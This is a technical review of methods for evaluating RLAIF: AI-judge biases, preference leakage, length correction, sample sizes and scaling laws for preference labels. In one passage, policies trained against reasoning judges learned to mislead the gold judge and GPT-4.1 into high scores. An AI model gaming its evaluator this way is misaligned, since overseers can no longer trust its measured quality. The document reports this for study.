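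Hiding model names matters for AI evaluators as well as for people. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Google's Gemini chose content labelled as Claude's 51% of the time, up from 11% without labels.

The checkpoint rule keeps a team from overstating its result by picking the best checkpoint and reporting the score used to pick it. If four checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of two points, the highest of the four will be about two points too high on average. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using fresh prompts for the human ratings. But an AI model helped choose their checkpoints, even for the policies trained on human labels. For each policy, they took four checkpoints with high rewards, had an off-the-shelf language model compare each one's responses with the starting model's, and read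 a dozen examples themselves.

### Human feedback against AI feedback

Lee and colleagues' results remain the standard example of such a comparison. People judged all the responses.

| Comparison | Result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF against the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF against the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
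| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF against the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

For summaries and helpfulness, people ranked the responses of several policies without ties, so one ranking of three responses gave three comparisons. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of responses. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 means that everyone gave the same ranking. Three people ranking at random would average 0.33, and the reported range corresponds to an average rank correlation between two people of only 0.40 to 0.55, though Lee and colleagues call the agreement reasonable.

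For harmlessness, people marked each response as harmless or harmful instead of ranking responses, because many were equally safe and therefore difficult to rank. The advantage of AI feedback is clearest on this measure, but a policy that refused every request would score 100%. Lee and colleagues trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the 88% doesn't show whether the harmlessness policy was still useful.

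### Correcting for length

The trained policies wrote longer summaries: an average of 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132 for the starting model. To estimate how much this helped them, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each pair of policies, A and B:

$$P(\text{A preferred})=\sigma(a+b\,\ell),\qquad \ell=\frac{\text{length of A's response}}{\text{length of B's response}}.$$

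The fit finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that best predict people's choices. Setting $\ell$ to 1 gives the corrected win rate, $\sigma(a+b)$, an estimate of how often A would win if both responses were equally long.

The curve can be roughly reconstructed from the published averages. RLAIF summaries were 1.24 times as long as the starting model's. A curve that gives a win rate of 71% at that length ratio and 59% at equal length has $b\approx 2.2$ and $a\approx -1.8$, and it predicts a win rate of 81% for summaries 1.5 times as long as the opponent's. Correcting for length removes 12 of the 21 percentage points by which RLAIF's win rate exceeded 50% in summarization, but only two of 13 in helpful dialogue.

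The length correction has a technical flaw because it uses the ratio of the two responses' lengths. If A's response is twice as long as B's in one pair and half as long in the next, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 instead of 1. This may explain why the correction lowered RLAIF's win rate over RLHF from 50% to 47%, even though RLAIF summaries were only 2% longer on average. Using the logarithm of the ratio fixes the averaging problem and also ensures that the corrected win rates of A over B and of B over A add up to 100%.

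Correcting win rates for length removes the judge's bias toward longer answers, but it can also remove real differences in quality. A longer summary, for example, may win because it covers more of the post. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), length had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores on one set of summaries, and correcting for it made the best candidates harder to identify. The correction helped on another dataset, where length was unrelated to quality. A study should therefore report win rates with and without the correction, along with the average output length at every point on the scaling axis. If only the uncorrected win rate rises, more feedback may have done little except make the policy's outputs longer.

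Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. After they corrected for length, neither human nor AI feedback meaningfully improved on the starting model for this dataset. Their main results cover the tasks on which feedback worked.

### People, AI models and automatic checks

People are the natural evaluators when the goal is a model that people prefer, but they are slow, expensive and less reliable than their use as the standard suggests. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. An AI evaluator can judge thousands of responses in an afternoon, but its errors are more likely than people's to be consistent.

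Tasks with checkable answers can be graded without relying on taste, but they cover only part of what preference training is for, and the checks are sometimes wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that a weak set of programming tests passed incorrect programs, with a false-positive rate of about 15%. The most sensible approach is to use AI evaluators for the whole curve, people for a random sample at every point, and automatic checks for skills that training might damage.

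### Why the evaluator must differ from the labeller

If the labeller also judges the finished policy, a high win rate shows only that the policy learned to satisfy the labeller, and any bias it learned from the labels raises its score. Sharma and colleagues chose this set-up to minimise the difference between the preferences used in training and testing. It is a reasonable way to compare how well two training methods satisfy a given labeller, but it can't establish that people would prefer the result.

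In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, and trained policies against those smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the gold judge's scores began to fall.

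Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with the gold judge, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to mislead it. The same strategy also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular benchmark. A separate evaluator is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because different models can share the same weaknesses. People should always read a sample of the winning responses as well.

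### Do AI evaluators prefer their own writing?

Many studies report that language models favour their own responses. The difficulty is that a model may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the evaluator's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and calculated

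$$\Delta=s(\text{own answer})-s(\text{another model's equally bad answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the evaluator picks that answer over the reference. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being better before the control, which reduced the bias to 20 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figure fell from 31% to slightly below zero.

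The remaining bias tended to be larger in larger models. On AlpacaEval, it was about zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, 5 points at 7 billion and 12 points at 32 billion. Replacing an evaluator with a bigger one can therefore make the bias worse. Most of these evaluators were models from 2024, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a newer study of medical questions, also found that every evaluator ranked its own answer more favourably than outside evaluators did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so blind comparison isn't enough to prevent it.

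### Preference leakage

An AI evaluator may also favour a policy that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a pretrained "student" model on each set, then used the three original models to compare the students. For students $i$ and $j$, with $W_{ik}$ as the win rate that student $i$ gets from evaluator $k$, the leakage score is

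$$\text{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right],\qquad \bar W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},$$

and likewise for $\bar W_j$. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's on 62% of prompts, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student on only 38%. The score is then 24%, close to the 23.6% that Li and colleagues measured for these two evaluators with Mistral 7B as the student. Changing the evaluator would reverse the winner.

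The effect was about as strong for the pair of Llama and Gemini but almost absent for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama. The score also can't show which evaluator is biased, because it compares the two with each other rather than with people. If GPT-4o were neutral and Gemini strongly favoured its own student, the score would still be positive.

Li and colleagues then varied how the data generator and the evaluator were related, and how the student learned:

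| Setting | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model generates the data and evaluates | 23.6% |
| Generator was itself trained on the evaluator's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series in the same family | 2.8% |
| Same model, student trained with DPO on its preference labels | 5.2% |
| Same model, responses used only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

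Leakage was 23.6% after imitation and 5.2% after DPO, so an evaluator that also served as teacher and labeller would probably favour imitation more. This weakens Sharma and colleagues' case that imitation is as good as feedback. But DPO may have leaked less only because it changed the student less, so heavier preference training could leak more.

Leakage also grew with the share of AI-written responses in the training data. A study that adds more of this data as it scales could therefore get a rising curve from leakage alone.

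Style seems to account for much of the effect. The evaluators couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to neutralise their style reduced one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling the evaluator to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores using a held-out set reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

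*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two small models on growing amounts of data written by Claude, then compared how Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged them. Claude's favouritism towards these models, relative to GPT's, didn't consistently grow with the amount of data. But the smallest training set already had 1,000 examples, so the test couldn't detect any favouritism that had stopped growing by then.

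The safest approach is to keep the AI judge used for evaluation entirely separate from training. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used one AI judge to supervise training and another, from a different model family, only for the final evaluation, never for tuning, early stopping or choosing between models. An RLAIF study should use two evaluators that are unrelated to each other, and keep both separate from the teacher and the labeller in the same way. If the evaluators rank the points on the scaling axis differently, people have to decide the ranking.

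### How many comparisons a study needs

Lee and colleagues' policy won 71% of comparisons with the starting model when the largest PaLM 2 supplied the labels, and 68% when the smallest did. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.218+0.206)}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}700$$

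independent comparisons. Halving the gap would quadruple the number.

Lee and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.07 for this difference. That implies about 1,500 comparisons per policy, if all were independent. A study of that size would miss a true three-point gap more than half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the size of the labeller doesn't matter.

Several ratings of the same prompt aren't independent. If two people's ratings of a prompt have a correlation of 0.4, three ratings contain about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Matching 3,700 independent ratings would then take about 2,200 prompts and 6,700 ratings. When the number of ratings is limited, it's better to add prompts than raters per prompt. A few hundred prompts with several raters each are enough to measure how much raters disagree.

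Comparing the two policies directly takes far fewer judgments. Under the Bradley-Terry model, policies that win 71% and 68% of the time against a common opponent would split 53.5% to 46.5% against each other. Detecting that difference takes about 1,600 comparisons in total, instead of 7,400. A study can use the fixed opponent to draw the curve and direct comparisons to test its most important steps.

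A small sample is enough to detect a large effect. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) trained a very small Qwen model with AI feedback and tested it on 24 held-out comparisons. The trained model's win rate over the starting model was 83%, with an interval from 71% to 94%. That is enough to show an improvement, but the interval is so wide that a second model on the scaling curve would have to be much better to be distinguishable from this one.

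### Correcting AI evaluations with human labels

A team can combine many cheap AI verdicts with a few human ones. The method, prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels to estimate the AI evaluator's bias and then subtracts it:

$$\hat W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-a_j).$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the AI evaluator prefers the policy's response and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is the same for a person. The first sum covers $N$ prompts that only the AI judged, and the second covers $n$ prompts that both judged. Suppose the AI evaluator gives the policy a win rate of 74% on 10,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts, it gives 73% and people give 66%. The AI's figure is 7 points too high, so the corrected win rate is 67%.

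The correction removes the bias on average, but it saves fewer human labels than one might hope. If the AI and human verdicts match on 80% of prompts, the corrected estimate in this example is only as precise as 550 human labels would be. Taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human win rate raises this to about 690. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this weighted average when the verdicts are yes or no and the prompts are a random sample. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, the gain in effective sample size is at most

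$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between AI and human verdicts. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.29 and the limit is 1.41, or about 700 labels.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the gain can't exceed a factor of two if the evaluator's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the policy's own score. They were thinking of new models, which may be better than the model that judges them. When the win rate is near 50%, the condition usually fails, because most evaluators agree with people more often than that. But at such a win rate, if errors are equally common in both directions, an evaluator would have to agree with individual people more than 85% of the time to beat a factor of two, and people often disagree with each other too much for that to be possible. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, the possible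 gain stayed below two for all six models.

An evaluator can save somewhat more labels than this limit allows if it gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, or if its task is much easier than the policy's, such as checking an answer against a reference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the evaluator's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate.

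Skipping the correction is risky even when agreement is high. If the AI evaluator agrees with humans 90% of the time on every policy, its win rate could still be 10 points too high for one policy and 10 points too low for another. Its ranking of the two is then certain to be correct only if their true win rates differ by more than 20 points. Humans also have to label outputs from every policy being compared, because a bias measured on the policy trained with 5,000 AI labels may be larger on the one trained with 80,000, which has had more opportunity to learn what AI models rate highly.

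### Checking for regressions

A rising win rate can hide a decline in something evaluators rarely notice. These checks cover the most likely problems:

| Possible regression | Check |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Compare each claim with the source text, or ask questions with known answers |
| Flattery | Ask the same question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, and count changed answers |
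| Reduced variety | Draw ten responses to each prompt and count how many differ in substance |
| Needless refusals | Count refusals of harmless requests |
| General knowledge | Run the same standard tests before and after training |
| Writing defects | Count stray symbols and repeated phrases before any clean-up |

Lee and colleagues looked for some of these by reading summaries. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, where the RLAIF policy didn't. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. In a blind test on 70 examples, people found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. But a simple preference test of that size would reliably detect only a split of about two to one, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

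One of their published examples shows how a good response can contain an easily missed error. The writer of the post bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000. The RLAIF summary is fuller than the starting model's and includes most of the important details, but it gives the price of the computer as 7,000.

The small Qwen study ran two of these checks alongside its win rate. Its measure of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 49.8% to 49.0%, a change within the noise. It also recalculated the win rate on the 16 comparisons in which the responses differed in length by no more than 100 characters, and got 77% instead of 83%.

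Reduced variety needs a separate test because a win rate normally uses one response per prompt. A policy that writes the same good summary every time can win as often as one that writes ten different good summaries. The lack of variety shows only when a user asks for a second suggestion, or when a developer applies best-of-N to the trained policy and gets N nearly identical responses.

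## Testing whether more AI labels help

A label-count curve shows how the quality of a reward model, or of a policy trained with it, changes as the number of labels increases. Plotting one with human judges requires several trained policies and thousands of comparisons for each. Researchers have mostly avoided that expense by testing only the reward models or by using another model in place of the judges.

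In the first version of *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained reward models on random subsets of their AI-labelled summary pairs and tested them on held-out human preferences. Accuracy was about 60% with 128 labels, and with 5,000 it was already close to the level reached with the full dataset of about 92,000. Accuracy rose similarly for reward models trained on human labels, but it kept improving slightly up to the largest training set. Lee and colleagues concluded that money might be better spent on a larger labelling model than on more labels.

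An early plateau also weakens the economic case for AI labels, because their low price saves more money when a team can use more of them. At the prices Lee and colleagues later estimated, 5,000 comparisons cost about $300 from the AI labeller and $3,350 from people, a saving of about $3,000. For all 92,000 comparisons, the saving is more than $56,000.

But this curve measures reward-model accuracy, and in the same project a less accurate reward model produced the better policy. Lee and colleagues didn't train policies on different numbers of labels, so the curve can't show how many labels it would take before the policies stopped improving.

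### The gold-reward design

Most other evidence comes from experiments in which a large reward model, the gold model, takes the place of people:

1. The starting policy writes pairs of responses.
2. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one.
3. Researchers fit smaller reward models, the proxies, to different numbers of these labels.
4. They optimise against each proxy, with best-of-N or reinforcement learning.
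5. The gold model scores the results at many points along the way.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion, and the main policy had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held out a tenth of them for testing.

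The proxy reward kept rising as optimisation increased, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon overoptimisation cancels the gain. Their values differ between methods. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, so it doesn't have to be estimated. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still held up to N = 60,000. A claim of predictability needs this kind of test, in which the formula is chosen before the results it forecasts are known.

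The paper illustrates overoptimisation with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge". Best-of-100 picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge, so the gold model's scores can be wrong too.

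Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold reward. The gold reward still rises in this case, so Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

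### The measured benefit depends on how hard you optimise

Suppose that $a$ is 1 and that quadrupling the labels lowers $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 (invented numbers). The formula for best-of-N then gives these gold rewards:

| Setting | Fewer labels | More labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Each proxy at its own peak | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-22,000 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.45 |

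The same extra labels look nearly useless under light optimisation but very valuable under heavy optimisation. The peak also moves from about best-of-150 to best-of-1,400. A label-count study should therefore measure an optimisation curve for each number of labels and report both the peak and the result at a fixed setting. A developer who plans to train only briefly should give more weight to the result at the fixed setting.

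KL divergence is a fair scale for this only when comparing runs of the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same gain. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Because these methods have no proxy reward model to score, the study used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward.

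### No clean law for the number of labels in 2022

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels, mostly with a 12-million-parameter proxy. More labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but $a$ and $b$ varied less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed near chance. Beyond that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. A pilot study with 1,000 labels could therefore find no benefit from adding labels, even when 10,000 would help a great deal.

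They also tested whether the improvement came from the longer training that more data brings. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684 and no gain in gold reward. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of updates as those four passes, gave 0.655 and a clearly higher gold reward. In this range, the new labels caused the gain.

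### A square-root-logarithmic law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing law in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget (the largest divergence allowed), the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}.$$

Their theory treats training as choosing from a long list of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$. Somebody compares $M$ pairs without knowing which prompt will come up, and the policy then picks a suitable response. Its gain $\Delta$, the expected reward above $\mu$, satisfies

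$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain once by the KL budget and once by the labels.

**The KL budget.** The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards $R$. For any $t>0$, the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over its choices is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, a standard property of the normal distribution. A general inequality then limits how much the average reward can rise when the choice probabilities move by a KL divergence of $K$:

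$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

**The labels.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of those suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best suitable response in the data. Bounding the expected maximum of those normal draws gives the same expression as before, with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

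Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. Comparing every possible pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses reveals their complete ranking. Because $\ln\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\ln 2M$, the resulting gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of only about $\sqrt2$ when $M$ is large. The law also holds for noisy labels, though noise lowers the guaranteed gain when there are few labels.

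The theory implies that developers should optimise harder as they collect more labels. Let $p$ be 0.01, an invented value. With 3,000 labels, the two bounds meet at about best-of-165, and sampling more responses than that can't raise the bound. With 300,000 labels, they meet at about best-of-16,000, but the bound rises only from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations.

### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model from Nvidia as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chat users. About a third of the prompts were about coding. The responses made 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in total, and training sets ranged from 600 pairs to all 300,000.

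They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and ran best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses in proportion to $e^{\lambda\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of optimisation. This approximates the result of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

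To each set of ten points they fitted $c+k\,f(M)$, with four choices of $f$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each fit explains, for some of the settings:

| Proxy and method | Labels | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, best-of-N | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, best-of-N | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
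| 1.7B, best-of-N | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, tilting | Noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and about a third of them contradict the gold model's ranking.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$. For the 0.6B proxy, $\ln M$ fits about as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Statistical tests favour $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range, so even if one were exactly right, fitting the other to ten such points would give an $R^2$ of about 0.998.

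The choice of formula matters little for planning. Going from 300,000 labels to 3 million would add 30% of the gain seen between 600 and 300,000 if performance grows with the square root of the logarithm of the label count, and 37% if it grows with the logarithm itself.

### What ten times as many labels would buy

Between 600 and 300,000 labels, a 500-fold increase, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ goes from 2.53 to 3.55. These are the returns to each tenfold increase, with AI labels at 6 cents:

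| Labels | Cost of the added labels | Increase in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | $324 | 0.42 |
| 6,000 to 60,000 | $3,240 | 0.37 |
| 60,000 to 600,000 | $32,400 | 0.33 |

Each row requires ten times as many labels as the one before and produces a slightly smaller gain. Repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 labels would take about 1.2 billion labels. The law therefore supports the claim that more labels help, but it also implies that large gains would be expensive. Cheaper labels don't change this much, because if the price fell tenfold, the same budget would cover only one more row.

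### What these experiments leave out

The gold model supplies the labels and also judges the result, so these experiments have the same weakness as an RLAIF study whose labeller is also the evaluator. They show only how well a small model learns the labeller's preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not detect any mismatch between the labels and human intent.

Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. Best-of-N and tilting both choose among responses the starting model has already written. The proxies therefore couldn't become less accurate as the policy changed, which can happen in reinforcement learning. The authors list human preferences and policy training as future work.

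The low end of their curve also needs some caution, because proxies with fewer labels received fewer updates. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with 600 labels received one update and the one with 300,000 received 500. Gao and colleagues' four-pass test suggests that extra updates alone achieve little, but they ran it with much smaller models and at least 2,000 labels. Training for more passes on the small datasets would have separated the effect of more labels from the effect of more updates.

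### Why more labels can't remove a systematic error

Consider pairs like the kitten summaries, where the longer summary includes a detail the post doesn't support. Suppose people prefer the short one in a share $h$ of such pairs and the labeller in a share $q$. A reward model that learns the labeller's preference from $n$ labels estimates the share as $\hat q$, with an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q-h)^2\big]=(q-h)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

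As $n$ grows, the variance (the second term) shrinks but the squared bias (the first term) does not. If $h$ is 0.60 and $q$ is 0.45, the squared bias is 0.0225. The variance falls to that level at 11 labels, and beyond that most of the error is bias.

More labels can even make the reward model more likely to rank the wrong summary higher. People prefer the short summary, but the chance that a majority of the AI labels favours it falls from 37% with 11 labels to 16% with 101 and 0.07% with 1,001.

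For these pairs, 11 human labels would do better than any number of AI labels, because the error of the human labels is $0.24/11$, or 0.0218. If the AI labeller's share were only two percentage points from people's, it would take 600 human labels to match an unlimited number of AI labels.

In the gold-reward design, $h$ equals $q$ by construction, so the bias term is always zero. In a real study, an independent evaluator can reveal the bias. If the labeller's score keeps rising with the number of labels while the evaluator's levels off, the proxy is still learning from the added labels but with no further benefit.

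### New prompts or more pairs per prompt

"More labels" can mean labels on new prompts or on more pairs for the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues increased only the number of prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Their curve may therefore mainly reflect the effect of more varied prompts.

A standard variance formula shows why the difference matters. With $P$ prompts and $m$ pairs per prompt, the random error in what the reward model learns is roughly

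$$V=\frac{1}{P}\left(s_{\text{prompt}}^2+\frac{s_{\text{pair}}^2}{m}\right),$$

where $s_{\text{prompt}}^2$ is the variance between prompts and $s_{\text{pair}}^2$ the variance between pairs for the same prompt. Let these be 1 and 4, again invented. With 100 prompts and 100 pairs each, $V$ is 0.0104. Doubling the pairs lowers it to 0.0102, while doubling the prompts halves it. On the same assumptions, cutting 300 pairs per prompt to 30 would save 90% of the labels and raise the variance by only 12%.

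Four runs would test whether it is better to spread labels over more prompts. A team could label 3,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts, with three pairs each, and 3,000 pairs from 100 prompts, with 30 each, then repeat both with ten times as many pairs per prompt. If the 1,000-prompt runs perform better at both sizes, the team should spend its money on finding more prompts to label. The prompts used to train the policy during reinforcement learning are a separate variable.

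### Two studies with millions of pairs

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained eight reward models on the best 26 million. They attribute the models' strong benchmark results to both scale and careful selection, but in their measurements selection accounts for most of the improvement.

One experiment compared raw and curated data, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million preference pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs from public datasets to a small, clean starting set didn't improve the reward model, but adding curated pairs kept raising its scores. Training on 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the total, was enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

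This is a concern for RLAIF because AI models had labelled much of the public data. But the labellers and their prompts varied, and many were probably weak by current standards, so the result doesn't show that 12 million labels from one good labeller would be useless. Some of the labels seem to have been backwards. When Liu and colleagues reversed pairs that their process had rejected and added them to the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

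They also compared ways of checking the labels, using one round of the process. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the AI judges' prompt raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the AI judges alone.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit of human labels came from information and tools, not human judgement alone. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. Adding AI-written notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain reached 3.2 points with the full procedure, which also let people use search engines, run code and consult AI models. The AI judges didn't have the same tools, so an AI labeller that can search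 and run code, as current models can, might close much of the gap.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly in *WorldPM* that preference modelling follows scaling laws like those of language modelling. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The votes are human judgements, so the study doesn't test AI labels, but it covers a wider range of label counts than any RLAIF experiment described here.

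The law held on only some of the tests. On answers with planted flaws, such as factual errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell steadily with more data for every model size. On questions with a correct answer, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The smallest never did, and the 7-billion-parameter one got worse on some tests. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no improvement at any size, and the loss sometimes rose. These tests, which included votes from chat users, expert ratings and GPT-4's judgements, are the closest to what RLAIF usually targets.

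The best amount of training data also depended on the benchmark. When the 72B reward model chose among 256 responses, its score on AlpacaEval peaked after 600,000 training pairs, while its score on Arena-Hard, another AI-judged benchmark, kept rising until 10 million. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model increasingly favored shorter answers as training went on. Arena-Hard's instructions call for concise answers, whereas longer answers tend to score higher on AlpacaEval. A team using only AlpacaEval would have stopped at 600,000 pairs and missed the later gains on Arena-Hard.

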